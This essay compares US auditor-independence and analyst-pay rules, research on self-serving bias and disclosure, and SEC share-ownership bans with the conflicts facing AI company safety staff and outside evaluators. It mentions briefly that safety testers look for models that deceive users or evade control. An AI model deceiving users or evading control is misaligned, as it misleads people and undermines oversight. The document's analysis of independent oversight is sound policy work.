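# Auditor Independence and Analyst Pay Rules as Models for AI Safety Staff

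## Auditors, research analysts and AI safety staff: the shared conflict

Auditor independence rules and research analyst rules are financial regulations for people who judge companies. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts and publicly states its opinion of them. The research analysts covered by these rules work for banks or brokers and publish forecasts and buy or sell ratings on companies' shares. Investors rely on both auditors and analysts, and both can lose money by giving an honest answer. US regulators have therefore restricted what auditors may own and what else they may sell to the companies they audit, and have tried to separate analysts' pay from their banks' deal-making.

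Safety staff at AI companies are in a comparable position. They assess the risks of their employer's models or advise on whether to build or release them, and they commonly hold shares in the company. Outside organisations also test a developer's models or review its safety claims, and they commonly depend on the developer for access. Rules modelled on those for auditors and analysts might make both groups' judgements easier to trust. How much they would help depends on how similar the jobs are and whether the original rules reduced bias.

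Someone paid to judge impartially has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose depending on what they conclude. The conflict lies in the person's position, so an auditor who has one may still give an honest opinion, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the opinion is honest.

### Auditors and analysts at work

A company's managers prepare its accounts and have obvious reasons to make the figures look good. The auditor's staff test the accounts by tracing a sample of recorded sales to contracts and payments, asking banks to confirm balances, watching employees count the stock in warehouses, and questioning the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. The auditor then signs an opinion, and in a clean one it states that the accounts are fair in all important respects. If it disagrees with the accounts, it can qualify or withhold its opinion, and either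 step alarms lenders and shareholders.

US law requires public companies to buy an audit every year. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, revised its auditor independence rules in December 2000, it said investors need an auditor "whose only master is the investing public" (SEC, 2000). Yet the company being audited pays the bill. An auditor that refuses to give a clean opinion may lose the client to a rival, and with it both the audit fee and any fees for non-audit services, such as consulting and tax work. Revenue from these services had risen steeply by 2000. One client usually provides a small part of a large accounting firm's income, but it can be most of the year's work for the partner who runs the audit.

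The SEC's revised standard has two parts, both useful well beyond accounting. The SEC defines independence as a state of mind, one of objectivity and lack of bias. An auditor lacks independence in fact if there is direct evidence of a biased mind. Such evidence seldom exists, because other people can usually judge a state of mind only from outward facts. So an auditor also fails the standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Accountants call this second requirement independence in appearance. The SEC insisted on it because an audit opinion gives investors little confidence if they doubt the firm's independence, however careful the work.

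Research analysts judge companies more loosely than auditors do. An analyst follows perhaps one or two dozen companies in one industry, forecasts their profits, talks to their managers and customers, and publishes reports that end in a rating and often a target price. Fund managers and private investors read these reports to help decide what to buy. No law requires a company to submit to an analyst's scrutiny. Because a rating is a forecast, an analyst can be badly wrong without having been dishonest.

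Research analysts at investment banks face a conflict of interest because of the bank's other business. Investment banks advise companies on mergers and sell their new shares and bonds to investors, and a single large deal can bring in tens of millions of dollars in fees. Research earns little by itself. If an analyst rates a company's shares "sell", its chief executive may well give the next deal to a competing bank, and may also stop taking the analyst's calls. An analyst whose employer does investment banking work for the company under review is called an affiliated analyst. Before the reforms, such an analyst could expect a larger bonus for helping to win the deal.

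### Safety staff and outside evaluators

The work of safety staff at an AI developer is less settled than an audit. Some test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for signs that a model deceives its users or evades control. Executives weigh their written findings when deciding whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. Many safety staff spend most of their time researching how to make models safer, and only part of it on anything like judging whether a model is safe to release. The conflict of interest arises in that judging, because an employer loses revenue, and perhaps its lead over competitors, when a finding delays a release. Such a finding may also lower the value of the tester's equity and annoy the people who decide whether the tester is promoted.

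Outside evaluators include nonprofit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and commercial testing firms. An evaluator typically gets access to a model for a limited period, runs its own tests and reports the results to the developer, the public or both. Some evaluators take no fee from the developers whose models they test, so they avoid the auditor's most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release or without its usual safeguards, and a developer that dislikes one report can give them less time or information for the next model, or not invite them at all.

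### Equity and vesting

Technology companies pay much of their employees' compensation in equity, which can be shares, options or share units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually its value on the day of the grant, so an employee with an option at $3 gains $80 if the share reaches $83. A share unit is a promise to deliver a share later. Employees come to own their equity over time, on a vesting schedule. In American technology companies, vesting often takes four years, and nothing vests in the first twelve months. Someone with 4,800 options who leaves after eighteen months would typically keep 1,800 and forfeit 3,000. Equity therefore gives employees a reason to want a higher share price, and vesting adds a reason to avoid resigning or being dismissed in the meantime. One proposal is to pay risk evaluators inside AI companies in cash. This would remove their exposure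 to the share price, but they would still have the ordinary reasons to avoid losing their jobs.

### Two scandals

Enron was an energy trading company in Houston and, by reported revenue, one of the largest companies in the United States. It kept large debts out of its published accounts by placing them in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In late 2001 it admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the accounts clean opinions. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies long before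 then. WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, disclosed a fraud in June 2002. The following month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain non-audit services to their audit clients and set up a public body to inspect audit firms.

Regulators already knew about the conflict when Enron failed. The SEC had published its revised independence rules almost exactly a year before the bankruptcy, after four days of hearings and nearly 3,000 comment letters. Representatives of two very large pension investors, CalPERS and TIAA-CREF, had asked the SEC to ban auditors from selling any other services to their audit clients. The SEC instead restricted a narrower list of services and required disclosure of the fees. Andersen and other commenters complained that four guiding principles in the draft were too general, and the SEC moved them from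 the rule to an introductory note. This history doesn't prove that consulting fees caused Andersen's failure at Enron, since the $25 million audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep the client happy.

The analysts' scandal began with the internet share boom of the late 1990s. Banks earned large fees by bringing young companies to the stock market, and their analysts recommended almost everything. Share prices began to collapse in March 2000, but many of the recommendations stayed in place. In April 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released internal emails from the bank Merrill Lynch in which its internet analysts, led by Henry Blodget, privately disparaged shares that the bank was recommending to the public. Without the emails, the recommendations might have been ordinary bad forecasting. The emails were rare direct evidence of the analysts' state of mind, the kind that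 the SEC's standard for auditors treats as proof of bias in fact. Merrill agreed to pay $100 million. In April 2003, ten banks settled jointly with regulators for about $1.4 billion and agreed, among other terms, to separate research from investment banking.

### The outsider and the employee

An audit firm is separate from the company it audits, with its own partners, premises and other clients. A regulator can list and forbid the ties between them, such as shareholdings, side contracts and job offers. An analyst, however, is employed and paid by the bank that wants the deal, and a regulator cannot cut that tie without abolishing the job. Rules for analysts therefore have to work inside the bank, by controlling who sets the analyst's pay and who may talk to whom.

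Outside evaluators resemble auditors in this respect, and safety staff resemble analysts, but neither match is close. A company that dismisses its auditor must by law hire another, so accounting firms as a group keep the work, and a firm that loses one client can approach thousands of other companies. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that falls out with two or three of them loses many of its potential clients.

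Safety staff face a stronger conflict of interest than analysts did. An analyst rates other companies, and a harsh rating loses the bank one customer. Safety staff assess the product their own employer depends on for revenue. Like analysts, they work for a conflicted employer, but they also hold the kind of shares in it that an auditor has to give up. Copying only the analyst rules would leave that shareholding in place, while copying only the auditors' ownership ban would leave the same executives in charge of safety staff's pay and careers.

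### Anthropic's stock market listing

The sums at stake became public in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The initial public offering raised a record $93.5 billion after the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91 and over 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Together these were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price of $83.

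Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the expected average at over $40 million per employee. Most employees hold less than that, because early hires hold so much. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have holdings above $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million, which would put a typical employee closer to $10 million than to $40 million.

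Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17. On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. Based on the holdings in the filings, each dollar on the share price is worth about $2.9 billion to Anthropic's staff, or some $550,000 per head on average. The fall from the first day's close to the close on 24 November therefore reduced the value of their holdings by roughly $44 billion. At these prices, options exercisable at $2.91 gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do, so they don't protect staff from a fall. Their holders are still rich after a steep fall, and an employee who is already rich may find it easier to deliver bad news, though these figures can't establish whether that is so.

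Nothing in the coverage connects November's fall with a safety finding. Reuters attributed the weakness in AI shares to doubts about the returns on AI spending, possible political obstacles to new data centres and leadership turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. But the valuation, at about 40 times the previous year's sales, rests mostly on growth that has yet to happen, and a safety verdict that delayed an important model would directly affect that growth. The listing has also extended Wall Street's old problem of analyst conflicts of interest to an AI company. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive as the shares fell below the offer price. Morgan Stanley was one of the underwriters, so any analyst there who rates Anthropic is an affiliated analyst.

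There is some evidence that equity does not keep AI researchers quiet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making models' aims match human intentions), wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported his remark and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic itself warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

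General warnings are a weak test of honesty, though, because they don't stop any product. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, Gil Luria, an equity analyst at the broker D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind unless the companies actually stopped buying computing power or training models. AI-related shares did fall on the next trading day, so the talk alone evidently bothered some investors. Safety staff are tested when a particular model has a release date, much as an auditor's honesty is tested when a client wants a signature on accounts that are wrong.

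Anthropic has accepted the case for disinterested oversight at the top of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees" with general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. But the trustees are several steps away from the tests on any given model, and the employees who run those tests work for a company that pays its staff heavily in equity.

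OpenAI has not yet gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in a September interview and gave safety and alignment work as a reason, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the most recent date but names no source for it. It also reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest fell short of its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. OpenAI's employees hold equity too, and a private funding round can change the value of that equity long before they can sell it on an exchange.

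## How a financial stake bends judgement

When a bad safety finding would lower the value of an employee's shares, that stake can affect the employee's verdict in two ways. The first is corruption, in which the employee concludes that a model is dangerous but knowingly reports that it is safe. The Merrill Lynch emails came close to documenting this among analysts. The second is unconscious bias, which may keep the employee from ever concluding that the model is dangerous and which the employee would sincerely deny. Suppose a tester tries twenty times to get a model to help with a biological weapon and succeeds three times. A tester who hopes for a clean result may look hard for flaws in those three trials, find some, and never check the other seventeen for mistakes that made the model look safer than it is.

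Penalties work better against corruption than against unconscious bias. Someone deciding whether to lie can weigh the gain against the risk of exposure, so a larger fine or a more valuable reputation gives them a reason to be honest. But people whose stake has biased them believe their own verdict, so they will assume that the penalties for lying are meant for others. The threat may make them recheck their work, but they will probably read the evidence the same way again.

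### The argument that independence is impossible

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that bias usually enters while the auditor is still interpreting the evidence. They said the accounting profession's code of ethics instead assumes that auditors form an unbiased opinion and are then tempted to misreport it. They called objectivity "psychologically impossible", even for honest auditors, under the existing arrangements, in which the client hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

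They thought several features of the job made the bias worse. Auditors know the managers a harsh opinion would hurt, but nobody can yet identify the investors who would be hurt by a lenient one. A client may leave immediately after a harsh opinion, whereas a lawsuit over a lenient one takes years and may never come. Accounting standards are also often vague enough to make a lenient reading defensible. AI safety testing shares these features, and its standards are even vaguer.

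In one set of experiments, participants played the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same case papers and tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, they paid a penalty, and a ruling that a judge had already made set the award. Before negotiating, each participant privately predicted that ruling. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were far apart were less likely to settle.

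The researchers tried to remove the bias by paying participants for accurate predictions and by having them write an essay arguing the other side's case, but neither had a measurable effect. Participants who had the bias explained to them and were tested on the explanation expected their opponents to be biased but still trusted themselves. Assigning the roles only after everyone had read the papers did help. The bias shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly, which suggests that a stake mainly affects how people take in evidence. Safety staff know which result their employer wants before testing starts, so the nearest equivalent for them may be to have someone grade a model's answers without knowing which model produced them.

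Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 version of this experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results, so the bias itself looks fairly solid. "Impossible" is still too strong a word for its effect on auditors, because an average difference between two groups doesn't show that every member is biased. Elsewhere in the article, the three authors describe the effect more modestly, as tipping marginal decisions in the client's favour.

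### Experiments on auditors and agents

Experiments on auditors are more relevant than those on litigants, because auditors are not supposed to take sides. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their responses. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

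An eight-point gap is modest, but the pressure on the auditors was modest too. The clients were imaginary, and the auditors gained nothing by pleasing them. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form's title included the words "independence and bias" and they had all recently come from the collapsed firm Arthur Andersen.

The same researchers then tried to separate the effect of money from that of working for someone. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over a company called E-Settle, with public advice from their agents. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation that was supposed to be impartial. Agents earned a $3 bonus if this valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued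 the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some the chance of future business from the person they advised. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a follow-up experiment, every agent received a flat $9, and sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million compared with $11.3 million). More than half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only a quarter were.

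Money may still matter. The experiment spread 56 agents over six combinations of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence is firmer that agents paid a flat fee were still biased. Safety staff paid entirely in cash would still work alongside people who want the model released. The agents had also just argued publicly for one side, and Moore and colleagues accept that some may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said. A tester who has told colleagues that a model looks fine may also want to stay consistent.

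### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, tried to explain how small biases could grow into a scandal like Enron. They use the term "moral seduction" for pressures that gradually build up and slant professionals' conclusions without their noticing. In their example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass, partly because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the unconscious bias has become corruption, and the auditor and client are both covering up what they did.

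This is a hypothesis about Andersen, drawn from research on how people become committed to past decisions, not a record of what its partners thought. The same could happen at an AI company that releases models every few months and judges each one against the last. Testers who accepted a doubtful safeguard in one model would find it awkward to reject the same safeguard in the next.

At every step, speaking up brings a certain and immediate loss, while staying quiet only risks a worse one later. People facing that choice tend to take the risk, even when they know the accounts are wrong. This is another reason distant penalties deter less than their size suggests.

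During the SEC's hearings in 2000, commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that an auditor had knowingly favoured a client, and the industry replied that nobody had produced a single audit tainted by consulting work. If most bias is unconscious, such a memo will rarely exist, but this also makes the theory of unconscious bias hard to refute in any one case. Researchers have to compare many judgements made with and without a conflict of interest, as field studies of audit fees and analysts' ratings try to do.

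Moore and colleagues put more faith in reviewers inside the firm, if the auditor respects them and cannot easily guess what they want to hear. Andersen had reviewers of this kind in its Professional Standards Group. They objected to some of Enron's accounting, but Andersen's leaders overruled them.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice.

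*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment with 147 students. Some, the estimators, saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned more the closer they came to its value. The others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. The jars held $18.16 on average. In one condition, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator saw a note in bold type disclosing this. The results below come from Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name.

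| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the increase. Their average estimate was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate the value of jars of coins. Individual estimates were further from the truth, and estimators earned less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

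The thesis also reports an experiment without this quirk, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, and those who had to disclose it in handwriting suggested prices about $52,000 above. Estimators' earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

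Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may feel freer to serve themselves once they have given a warning, an effect known as moral licensing. They may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to give their advice less weight. Disclosure can put pressure on the recipient too, since rejecting the advice may look like accusing the adviser of bias.

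Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. In an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and recipients learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it worked when investors could punish bad advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because the advisers knew the true answer lay within a narrow range and could be caught if they went outside it. Cain is defending his own work, but Church and Kuang had acknowledged that sanctions would be weaker where bad advice might just be bad luck. The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure backed by sanctions deters liars but does little about sincere bias. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports a later coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy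 concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

An AI company could require its testers to disclose in every safety report how much equity they hold. This would tell executives little, since they already know how the company pays its staff. Outside readers would learn of the testers' stake but would still have to guess how far to discount the findings.

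### Group loyalty and legal liability

*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000; final version 2002) challenged the claim that auditors cannot be independent. In each of 44 pairs of students, one played a manager and the other an auditor. The manager decided how much to steal, and the auditor decided how much fraud to expect. A trusting auditor spent less on the audit but risked paying damages later.

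In King's experiment, auditors chose the trusting option 42% of the time when managers could not communicate. King then let managers make non-binding promises and behave well in practice rounds where honesty cost them nothing. Trust rose to 68%, although these managers chose the highest level of theft in 62% of rounds. In another version, the auditors also worked through the instructions together and knew that King would reveal which of them had run up the largest damages. Trust fell to 48%, although the financial incentives were unchanged.

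In King's experiment, the fear of embarrassment in front of other auditors largely cancelled the effect of the managers' charm. But the experiment had only eleven pairs in each condition, and it tested misplaced trust, which is not quite the same as bias from owning shares. Group loyalty will help only if the group admires people who find problems. King's auditors had a common interest in avoiding damages, but colleagues in a real audit firm may care more about fees, and an AI tester's colleagues usually hold the same equity as the tester.

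A broader objection is that students playing for a few dollars are poor stand-ins for professionals who could face a lawsuit or lose their licence. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud. They doubt that such risks exactly cancel the pressures towards bias, but their experiments cannot show how much bias would remain. Some evidence suggests that professional training is not enough to prevent bias. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which doctors and financial planners showed bias when judging conflict of interest rules for their own fields. That research did not test the effect of legal liability either.

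In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC, Bazerman and Loewenstein went further, calling attempts to deter unconscious bias "doomed to failure" and urging the SEC to forget about better training or stronger sanctions. Their claim goes beyond the evidence. A fine can lead an audit firm to pay for a second reviewer or turn down a risky client, even though it cannot make a partner notice a bias. Safety staff have no professional licence to lose, so even this indirect pressure is weaker for them.

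### The personal cost of raising an alarm

In a hypothetical case, a tester with $3 million in equity and a salary of $300,000 finds signs of a serious fault in a model. The tester expects that reporting it would delay the release and cut the share price by 20%. The tester would therefore expect to lose $600,000 by reporting the fault, or two years' salary before tax.

Staying silent is also risky, because the fault may come to light after release. Suppose the tester would then lose two years' salary, worth $600,000, and half the value of the shares, worth $1.5 million, for a total of $2.1 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is $210,000, which is $390,000 less than the cost of reporting. On money alone, silence is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above about 29%. With $10 million in equity, closer to the estimates for a typical Anthropic employee, reporting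 would cost $2 million and the threshold would rise to about 36%.

A tester willing to lie could make this calculation and decide to keep quiet. A personal fine could change that decision, but with a 10% chance of exposure, the fine would have to be $3.9 million to make the two costs equal.

An honest tester has a different problem, because the 10% is itself a judgement about how serious the fault is. From the same test results, a disinterested person might put the chance of exposure at 35%, which would make reporting cheaper even for someone who cared only about money. A tester who has explained away a few worrying results might sincerely put it at 20%, which would make silence look cheaper. A fine is less effective against this error, because the tester multiplies it by the same mistaken probability.

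This calculation leaves out conscience, which is why many safety staff took the job. It also leaves out the harm a false alarm can do to a career. If the fault turns out to be harmless, the share price may recover, but managers may remember who delayed the release when they next decide on promotions.

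## The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients

The tester with $3 million in equity expected to lose $600,000 by reporting a fault. An auditor who finds a serious fault in a company's accounts does not face such a loss, because US rules forbid the auditor to own the company's shares. The ban is part of Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's regulation on company accounts. The rule opens with the general test described earlier, which requires independence in fact and in appearance. It then lists ties that automatically fail the test, starting with financial ones. The list is not exhaustive, so an accounting firm with none of these ties can still fail the general test.

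### What auditors may not own

Under the SEC's current rule, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accounting firm loses its independence from an audit client if the firm, a covered person or a covered person's immediate family has any direct investment in the client, however small, including shares, bonds and options. The ban covers the whole financial year under audit and the time the firm spends working for the client, so a partner cannot hold the shares for most of the year and sell them just before signing the opinion. The client's parent company and subsidiaries generally count as part of the client.

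A limit of zero is easier to check than a higher one, because a computer can compare a list of holdings with a list of clients. With a higher limit, someone would have to decide whether each stake was big enough to matter, and the first person to decide would usually be its owner.

Indirect investments, such as those held through a fund, break the rule only if they are material, meaning large enough to matter. The rule sets no general threshold, but in the late 1990s accountants usually treated a holding below 5% of its owner's net worth as immaterial, according to *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000).

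Most ordinary funds are "diversified", a legal category that limits how much a fund can concentrate its money in a few companies. A covered person may own up to 5% of a diversified fund that invests in a client. If an investment vehicle is not diversified and has at least 20% of its money in the client, a stake in it counts as a direct investment and breaks the rule at any size. The same is true of a stake in any fund whose investments the covered person helps to choose.

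Debts can also give an auditor a stake in a client. The rule bars most loans between covered persons and a client or its influential directors and shareholders. Ordinary car loans are exempt, as are student loans and home mortgages that the borrower took out before becoming a covered person. Someone who audits a bank must keep credit card and other consumer debts there to $10,000 or less, and savings there within the insured limit. An audit client also may not invest in its accounting firm.

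### Who the ban covers

The SEC defines covered persons by how close they are to the audit. They include everyone on the audit team, including specialists the team consults on technical points. They also include everyone in the "chain of command", which means those who supervise the audit, at every level up to the accounting firm's chief executive, those who check its quality, and those who assess the lead partner's performance or recommend the partner's pay. Partners and managers who do ten or more hours of non-audit work for the client are also covered persons, as are all the partners in the lead partner's office, which can be a practice group or a place.

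The ban also covers the auditors' chain of command. An AI company that took equity away from its testers but left it with their managers and the chief executive would be copying only part of the rule.

A covered person's spouse (or spousal equivalent) and dependants face the same ban. Parents, siblings and adult children may own shares in the client if they hold no more than 5% of the company and do not control it. The 5% limit also applies to the accounting firm's other professional staff.

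### The three exceptions

Someone who receives a client's shares through an inheritance or an unsolicited gift must sell them as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after the person both knows about the shares and has the right to sell them.

The second exception helps an accounting firm take on a new client. Without it, a firm hired in October to audit the calendar year could fail the test because one of its partners had owned the client's shares in March. The exception allows such holdings if the firm did not audit the previous year's accounts and everyone has sold before the firm signs the engagement letter or starts any audit work, including planning, whichever comes first.

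The third covers relatives who receive shares or options as pay. It applies only to the immediate family of people who are covered because of their office or their non-audit work, and only if the relative could not take part in the employer's pay or benefits plan without receiving the shares. The relative must sell the shares within 30 days of being allowed to, but may keep unexercised options.

Suppose a tax partner works in the same office as the lead auditor of an AI company, and her husband is an engineer at that company. If the company's pay plan gives him no alternative to stock options, an exception to the ban lets him hold them for years, although their value rises and falls with the share price. The exception ends if she joins the audit team. This exception is the part of the rule closest to the situation of an AI company's employees, but it offers them little, because it covers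 only the families of people loosely connected to an audit.

### Four cases

If the lead partner's spouse owns ten shares in the client, worth $500, the firm is not independent, however rich the couple are. It may still avoid the consequences under a separate provision for innocent mistakes if the partner did not know about the shares, the couple sold them promptly once the partner or the firm found out, and the firm had an adequate system for preventing such lapses. If the partner had no connection with the audit and worked in an office that took no part in it, the spouse could keep the shares.

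The lead partner also has $300,000 in a diversified index fund, and the client makes up 2% of the fund. That gives the partner a $6,000 interest in the client, twelve times the value of the spouse's shares. The rule allows this investment unless the accounting firm also audits the fund or another member of its fund group. A rule based only on the amount of money at stake would be stricter about the index fund than about the shares. But $500 of a client's shares looks worse to an outsider than an index fund does, and the partner cannot affect the fund's value much by being lenient to one company in it.

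In the third case, a manager on the audit team inherits 1,000 of the client's shares from an aunt, and the estate takes five months to release them. The 30 days allowed for selling start only when the manager is free to sell. Until then, the manager can keep auditing the company, even knowing that the shares are coming. The rule requires a sale as soon as practicable, so the manager should not use the whole 30 days to wait for a better price.

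A junior auditor in Denver who has nothing to do with a client audited from New York is not a covered person and may buy its shares. If the company is worth $2 billion, the 5% limit would let the junior own up to $100 million in shares. If the junior joined the audit, even briefly, owning any shares would break the rule. Some firms have set stricter rules. Before its 1998 merger, Price Waterhouse barred all its professional staff from investing in any audit client, except through certain mutual funds.

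### PricewaterhouseCoopers

Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in July 1998 to form PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Six months later, the SEC (1999) censured the new firm over more than 70 instances in which partners, managers or the pension fund had bought securities of audit clients. The investigation had begun at Coopers & Lybrand's office in Tampa, Florida. PwC told its partners that the Tampa violations were "aberrant". The settlement required PwC to investigate the whole firm while an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella, supervised.

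In March 1999, PwC sent a questionnaire to about 39,000 people and warned them that a false answer could be a crime. Fardella and colleagues reported the following January that staff had admitted 8,064 violations. Of the firm's 2,698 partners, 1,301 (48%) reported at least one, compared with under 2% of other staff. The rules then applied to every partner for every audit client, and partners also had more money to invest. Partners who reported violations averaged five each, and 153 had more than ten.

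In some ways, the total makes PwC look worse than it was. Investments in five funds from the same family counted as five violations. One partner's single holding counted as 35, because he was the second reviewer on the audits of 35 related funds. More than half of the violations involved mutual funds, and nobody recorded what the holdings were worth. PwC attributed 46% of the violations to the merger, which had given each partner a second set of clients to avoid investing in, but Fardella's team checked a sample and found that about a quarter of those attributions were wrong.

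The total is too low in one respect, because it depends on people reporting themselves. PwC then audited a random sample of its staff and found that the overwhelming majority of the partners sampled had failed to report at least one violation, despite the warning about prosecution. Most of the failures seem to have come from carelessness. People commonly said that they had not checked the list of forbidden companies, had misunderstood the rules or had not known what their spouses owned. At least one person admitted breaking the rules on purpose.

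In most violations, the owner did no work for the client. The more serious cases involved 60 people who had worked on audit-related services for 33 clients in which they or their families had a prohibited interest, often through an affiliate of the client. The SEC reviewed these cases and let all 33 companies' filings proceed.

PwC's chairman and chief executive called the findings "embarrassing" in a letter to partners but insisted that nobody's objectivity had suffered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*. Fardella and colleagues found no sign that the holdings had affected an audit, but they had not looked for one, so their report neither supports nor contradicts the firm's claim. The report shows that a ban that relies on people's memory and honesty will miss many violations, even at an audit firm.

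### A narrower ban with better tracking

In December 2000, eleven months after the PwC report, the SEC narrowed the ban. The old ban covered all of a firm's partners, some of its managers and their families. The SEC decided that a rule aimed at people who could influence the audit would protect independence and be easier to follow. The old ban also restricted far more people than it had when it was last revised in 1983, because the proportion of American households that owned shares, directly or through funds, had risen from 19% to 48%, and more couples had two careers.

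The large accounting firms generally supported the change, in which they had an obvious interest because the old rules limited their staff's investments and the jobs that staff's relatives could hold. The objectors included former heads of these firms. Michael Cook, who had run Deloitte & Touche, thought no partner should have a financial interest in any of the firm's audit clients, and Ray Groves, formerly of Ernst & Young, also preferred to keep the ban on direct investments by all partners. The wider ban had some logic, since partners share in the firm's profits and may have informal influence over audits. But PwC's experience suggests that it also produced thousands of trivial breaches by people with no part in the audits concerned. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said most of the violations the SEC had found were technical.

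The new rule asked more of the accounting firms' own systems in return. A firm that audits more than 500 SEC-registered companies can use the provision for innocent mistakes only if it has:

- an automated system to identify investments by partners and managers that might break the rules
- an up-to-date list of forbidden companies for all professional staff
- written policies, regular training and a named senior manager in charge
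- a yearly programme of internal inspection and testing
- a way to discipline people who break the rules
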